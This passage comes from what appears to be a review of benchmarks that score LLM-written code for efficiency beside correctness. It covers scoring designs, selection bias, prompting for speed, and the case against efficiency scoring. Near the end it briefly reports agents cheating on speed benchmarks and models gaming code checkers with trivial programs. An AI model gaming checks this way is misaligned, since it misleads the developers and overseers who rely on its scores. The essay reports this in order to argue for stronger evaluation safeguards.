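All three benchmarks explicitly instruct the agent to make code faster. SWE-fficiency's instructions tell it to run the workload, edit the code, check whether it runs faster, and try something else if it doesn't. The agent can assume that a worthwhile improvement exists, because every task comes from one. Chen and colleagues note that performance engineers usually start with signs that a system is slow and have to decide for themselves what is worth fixing.

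A developer who asks an agent for a new feature gives it none of this help. The agent may write a slow first version and never time it, even if it could easily have found the problem when asked. GSO and SWE-fficiency therefore can't show which model writes the most efficient code by default. A benchmark such as ENAMEL does not show which agent is best at repairing slow code either. Asking for efficient code made little difference to ENAMEL's scores, but those models answered without running anything. An agent can time each change and keep the ones that make the code faster.

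For a team that already knows which part of its software is slow, GSO and SWE-fficiency resemble the work much more closely than any benchmark of short functions. But they measure only running time, so a patch can earn full marks even if it doubles a library's memory use or no maintainer would want to look after it.

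## How to score efficiency beside correctness, and the case against doing so

A benchmark that measures both correctness and efficiency still needs a way to turn the two into a ranking. Designers have four main options, and their choice can change which model ranks first on the same test results.

The simplest method is to report how many tasks a model solved and, in a separate column, how efficient its correct programs were, as EffiBench does. A joint score instead gives every failed task zero and averages over all tasks, as Mercury's Beyond and ENAMEL's eff@k do. A weighted composite averages separate scores for correctness, efficiency and perhaps other qualities, using weights the designer chooses. Pareto comparison needs no weights and ranks one model above another only if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

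### How solving hard tasks can make a model look slow

Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Models A and B both solve the easy tasks, with programs that take 1.2 times as long as the fastest known solution. Only A solves the hard tasks, and its programs for those take twice as long as the fastest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 100 | 60 |
| Average running time on the model's own solved tasks (fastest = 1) | 1.52 | 1.20 |
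| Average running time on the 60 shared tasks | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Joint score | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Model A looks slower than model B only because of selection bias. Each model's average covers only the tasks it solved, so A's includes slow solutions to harder tasks that B failed. A developer who chose B for its speed would not get a faster program on any task.

The joint score here divides the fastest time by the program's time and gives failures zero. Averaged over all programs, it equals the pass rate times the average score of the correct programs, so A gets 1.00 × 0.70 and B gets 0.60 × 0.83. As with EffiBench-X's score, readers also need the pass rate to tell whether a low score comes from failures or slow programs.

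A composite of the same two numbers ranks A first if the pass rate has more than a quarter of the weight, and B first if it has less. A Pareto comparison can't rank the models if it uses each model's own average, because A solves more tasks but B looks faster. If it uses the shared-task average, A wins.

*Do LLMs Dream of Energy-Efficient Code?* (Di Bernardo, Capozzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the energy used by models' solutions to 812 EffiBench problems. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs used 1.48 times as much energy as the human solutions, and GPT-4o's used 1.68 times as much. The abstract calls GPT-3.5 Turbo the best model, but it solved only 54.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 78.5%. GPT-4o also had more programs that were at least 10% more energy-efficient than the human ones, with 262 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 185. GPT-4o's average may be worse because it solved harder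 problems, though a few very wasteful programs could have the same effect.

Comparing models only on shared tasks removes the bias but discards information. Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*, kept only the EffiBench problems that all ten of their models had solved with every prompt. For Python, that left 76% of the easy problems but only 42% of the hard ones. Yet prompts made the most difference on the hard problems, cutting energy use by up to 33%, compared with at most 3% on the easy ones. Comparing two models at a time, as EvalPerf does, loses fewer tasks.

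### Composites and Pareto comparison in practice

*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced RACE, a benchmark that scores readability, maintainability, correctness and efficiency. Its overall score matches a simple average of the four. OpenAI's o1-mini came first of 28 models with 63.5, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 62.3. If efficiency counted three times as much as each other quality, Claude would lead by 59.3 to 59.1. Neither set of weights is wrong, so the ranking partly reflects the designers' preferences.

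A composite score can also reward incorrect programs. In RACE, a version of Code Llama 34B had the lowest correctness score of all the models (19.2%) and the highest score on a standard maintainability index (85.3 out of 100). The index depends on factors such as length and the number of branches. RACE apparently calculates it for incorrect programs too, and these may be short and simple because they leave out part of the task.

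Pareto comparison avoids arbitrary weights but often produces no winner. The next table comes from *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024), which tested several ways of getting GPT-4o to speed up correct Python programs.

| Method | Still correct | Speed-up | Memory reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 66.6% | 1.64× | 1.10× |
| Instruction with two worked examples | 65.8% | 1.62× | 1.12× |
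| Revision using test results | 60.8% | 2.19× | 1.22× |
| Revision using test results and written feedback | 58.8% | 2.39× | 1.22× |
| Revision using written feedback only | 47.8% | 2.72× | 1.25× |

In a Pareto comparison of correctness and speed, the plain instruction narrowly beats the version with worked examples, and this is the only pair in which one method beats the other. When memory is included, no method beats any other. Each added measure gives a weak method another way to avoid being beaten, so Pareto comparison works better for eliminating poor choices than for ranking good ones.

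For a public leaderboard, separate columns are the safest design, provided the efficiency column compares two models only on tasks that both have solved. If the leaderboard needs a single ranking, a joint score is better than a composite, because a composite lets a model make up for wrong programs with fast or tidy ones.

### Default speed or speed on request

Designers must also decide whether to ask the model for fast code. If they set an ordinary task and time the result, they measure how efficient the model's code is by default, which matters to the many users who never mention speed. But when the prompt doesn't ask for speed, a simple program may be a more sensible answer than a fast one, so a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't have written something faster.

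Zheng and colleagues argue that no single standard of efficiency suits every user, since some have little memory to spare and others need an answer quickly. RACE therefore uses 101 LeetCode tasks with explicit requirements for time, memory or both. Each task has two reference solutions, one that runs faster and one that uses less memory. As in Mercury's Beyond, a solution scores 100 if it matches the better reference and 0 if it does no better than the worse one.

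On this scale, o1-mini scored 60.3 for speed and 40.0 for memory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.8 and 49.7. Which model is better might depend on whether the user wants to save time or memory. But o1-mini was tested on only a random 30% of the tasks, about 30, so its small lead in speed is weak evidence that it writes faster code.

Explicit requests also make memorised answers less useful. To test this, the RACE team trained a small model on the benchmark's source problems. After ten passes through the data, it scored 97.6% on HumanEval+ and 43.8 overall on RACE, while a copy trained on other material scored 22.6% and 19.1. The leak inflated the HumanEval+ score more, but it still more than doubled the RACE score.

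*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) has 397 tasks that ask a model to improve the speed, resource use, maintainability or security of existing code. In 113 of them, the model has to speed up a Python program, and the grader runs the original developer's faster version and the model's version 25 times each. As in SWE-fficiency, an edit that breaks the program is scored as a speed-up of 1, meaning no change. An edit that slows the program down gets the same score. This is fairer than zero for an editing task, where there is a working version to fall back on, but zero makes more sense when a model writes a program from scratch.

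NoFunEval also has 98 tasks from Android apps. It scores these by how closely the text of the model's edit resembles the developer's, because code written for so many different devices is hard to run. This score doesn't measure whether the app became faster, and it penalises good solutions that differ from the developer's.

### Does asking for speed break programs?

Older models often lost correctness when they made code faster. In *NoFunEval*, GPT-4 achieved an average speed-up of 1.30 when given a simple request, and 67.8% of its edited programs were correct. Hints about which programming ideas to use raised the speed-up to 2.38 but lowered correctness to 59.2%. With the same hints, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correctness fell from 69.2% to 48.0%. However, a single worked example improved both measures for GPT-4 compared with the simple request, raising its speed-up to 1.84 and its correctness to 69.3%.

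Waghjale and colleagues found that none of their methods improved efficiency without losing correctness. Training came closest to preserving correctness. After they trained DeepSeek Coder 7B on sequences of programmers' own improvements, 69.8% of its edits were correct, but its programs ran only 1.01 times as fast as the originals.

These tasks start from correct programs, so an edit can break a program but not make it more correct. A developer with good tests could discard the failed edits and keep the fast ones, so GPT-4o's 2.72-fold speed-up might be useful even though more than half of the edits failed. The loss of correctness matters much more when the tests are weak.

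When Di Bernardo and colleagues asked models to write energy-efficient code from scratch, most solved slightly fewer problems, and the code often used more energy. On problems that GPT-4o solved both with and without the request, the request raised its code's energy use by 17% on average. Energy use fell by at least 10% on 167 problems and rose by at least 10% on 202.

Requests for efficient code seem to work better with newer models. Rekhi and colleagues tried eight prompts for energy efficiency on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The total energy used by the models' Python code fell by 9% to 25%, depending on the prompt, but most of the large gains came from three models. The best prompt reduced the energy used by GPT-5.6 Terra's code by only 5% and by Gemini's by 11%. Savings in C++ were smaller for most models, perhaps because the compiler had already removed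 some of the waste.

The same prompt also had different effects on different models. A follow-up message asking for a more energy-efficient version cut the energy use of MiniMax M3's Python code by 28% but raised that of gpt-oss-120b's by 74%. Because the comparison covers only problems that every model solved with every prompt, it can't show whether asking for efficiency made any programs incorrect.

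A benchmark that prompts models for fast code should therefore publish its exact prompt, preferably use more than one, and report correctness with and without the request for speed. Default efficiency is the better main score for a leaderboard, since it doesn't depend on finding the right wording for each model. Scores from prompts that request speed are more useful to people who already know they need fast code.

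### The case against scoring efficiency

The classic objection is that most code never limits a program's speed. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in 1974 that programmers should ignore small efficiencies about 97% of the time, because "premature optimization is the root of all evil." If a function accounts for 1% of a program's running time, making it a hundred times faster shortens the total by less than 1%. Even Rua and colleagues, who support efficiency scoring, describe many LeetCode problems as so trivial that all accepted solutions take practically the same time. Only 886 of the 1,973 problems they considered for their leaderboard passed their tests for measurable differences.

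In the same article, Knuth also warned against neglecting the other 3%, and a benchmark can focus on tasks of that kind. Scores on those tasks give some indication of how well models write demanding code but little indication of how much time or energy a typical user would save, so leaderboards shouldn't present them as a measure of those savings.

A related argument is that optimisation can wait. Developers can write the simplest program first, run a profiler (a tool that records where a program spends its time) and then improve only the slow parts. Coding agents strengthen this argument because they can now do much of the later work. Di Bernardo and colleagues tested a basic version of this approach by giving models their own correct programs and a profiler's report. GPT-4o's average energy use fell from 1.68 to 1.32 times that of the human solutions, but some programs stopped working correctly,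 and the share of problems with a correct solution fell from 78.5% to 71.9%.

Profiling helps most when a few slow functions cause most of the delay, and less when small inefficiencies are spread throughout the code. Rua and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Rua and Ali that AI-generated Android apps contained ten times as many known performance mistakes for their size as human-written apps. This suggests that fixing a few slow functions might not be enough, though it doesn't mean the apps were ten times slower. Optimising later also requires someone to notice the problem, and users who don't read the code may never run a profiler.

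Faster code may also be harder to read. For *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) held two workshops with software practitioners, who put maintainability and readability first and worried that generated code would be expensive to maintain. They would have reason to dislike ENAMEL's 43-line solution for counting sevens.

Speed and readability don't always conflict. One LeetCode problem is to count the routes across a grid from corner to corner, moving only right or down. GPT-4o first filled in a table with two nested loops. After seeing a profiler's report, it used Python's built-in function for counting combinations, which takes one line and is much faster. Where the goals do conflict, benchmark designers can reduce the harm to readability by giving full marks to any program that is fast enough for the task. A score that keeps rising with every small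 saving encourages models to write unreadable code for almost no benefit.

Waghjale and colleagues argue that running times from researchers' own computers vary too much for others to reproduce, so they run every program on the same type of rented cloud machine, with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. When they repeated the experiment three times with two models, the speed measures had a margin of error of only about 1%. However, tests on a standard machine can't show whether a program would be equally fast on other hardware, such as a phone.

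Finally, any published score invites gaming, and agents have already cheated on the speed benchmarks. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives examples from other measures of code quality. Some models learned to satisfy an automatic code checker without satisfying human reviewers, and others learned to write trivial programs that triggered no warnings. When Kadam had four models revise their code in response to a checker, the number of warnings fell, but a language model judge rated the code of all four lower.

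Correctness scores can be gamed too, so the risk of gaming is more a reason to improve safeguards than to ignore efficiency. Strong hidden tests and varied inputs make cheating harder, and separate columns for each score let readers see whether a gain in speed came with a loss elsewhere. Small research teams may struggle to pay for these measures and keep them up to date.

### Why efficiency before security or maintainability?

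If a benchmark can add only one more score, security is a better choice than efficiency for many kinds of software, because an insecure program can expose its users' data, while a slow one wastes time and electricity. *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the server side of an application in 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks. The graders first check that the application works, then attack it. Even the leading models of early 2025 rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the attacks succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs.

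Researchers study efficiency more often than maintainability. In the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed, security accounted for 33.6% of the qualities studied, efficiency for 23.3%, maintainability for 17.2% and readability for 12.9%. The practitioners in their workshops would have put maintainability and readability first. Two workshops can't represent a whole industry, and programmers of games or trading systems might have answered differently, but these workshops don't support putting efficiency first.

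Efficiency is appealing partly because it is easier to measure than readability or maintainability. A computer can time a program, but judging whether a colleague will understand it usually takes a person or a language model. RACE gave a high score to a model that got most of its programs wrong, which suggests that automatic checks for maintainability can be misleading.

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can judge several qualities at once. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, but the tests clearly left out much of what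 maintainers wanted.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that builds this judgement into its grading. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped to create it, spending over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. For each task, the maintainer lists "blockers", which are faults that would stop them from accepting a change, as well as less serious criteria such as style. A change with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. This composite score has a gate, so neat code cannot make up for a serious fault.

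In one task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function would affect only the first line. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, at just 13.4%, though stronger models have appeared since.

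Speed can be a blocker too, if the maintainer decides that a slow solution is unacceptable for that task. This answers several objections to scoring efficiency, because a model isn't penalized for writing plain code where speed doesn't matter. But the approach takes more expert time than most benchmark makers have. Outsiders also can't check the maintainers' choices, because Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Lu and colleagues don't report how many tasks have a speed requirement, so a buyer can't use the overall score to find the model that writes the fastest code.
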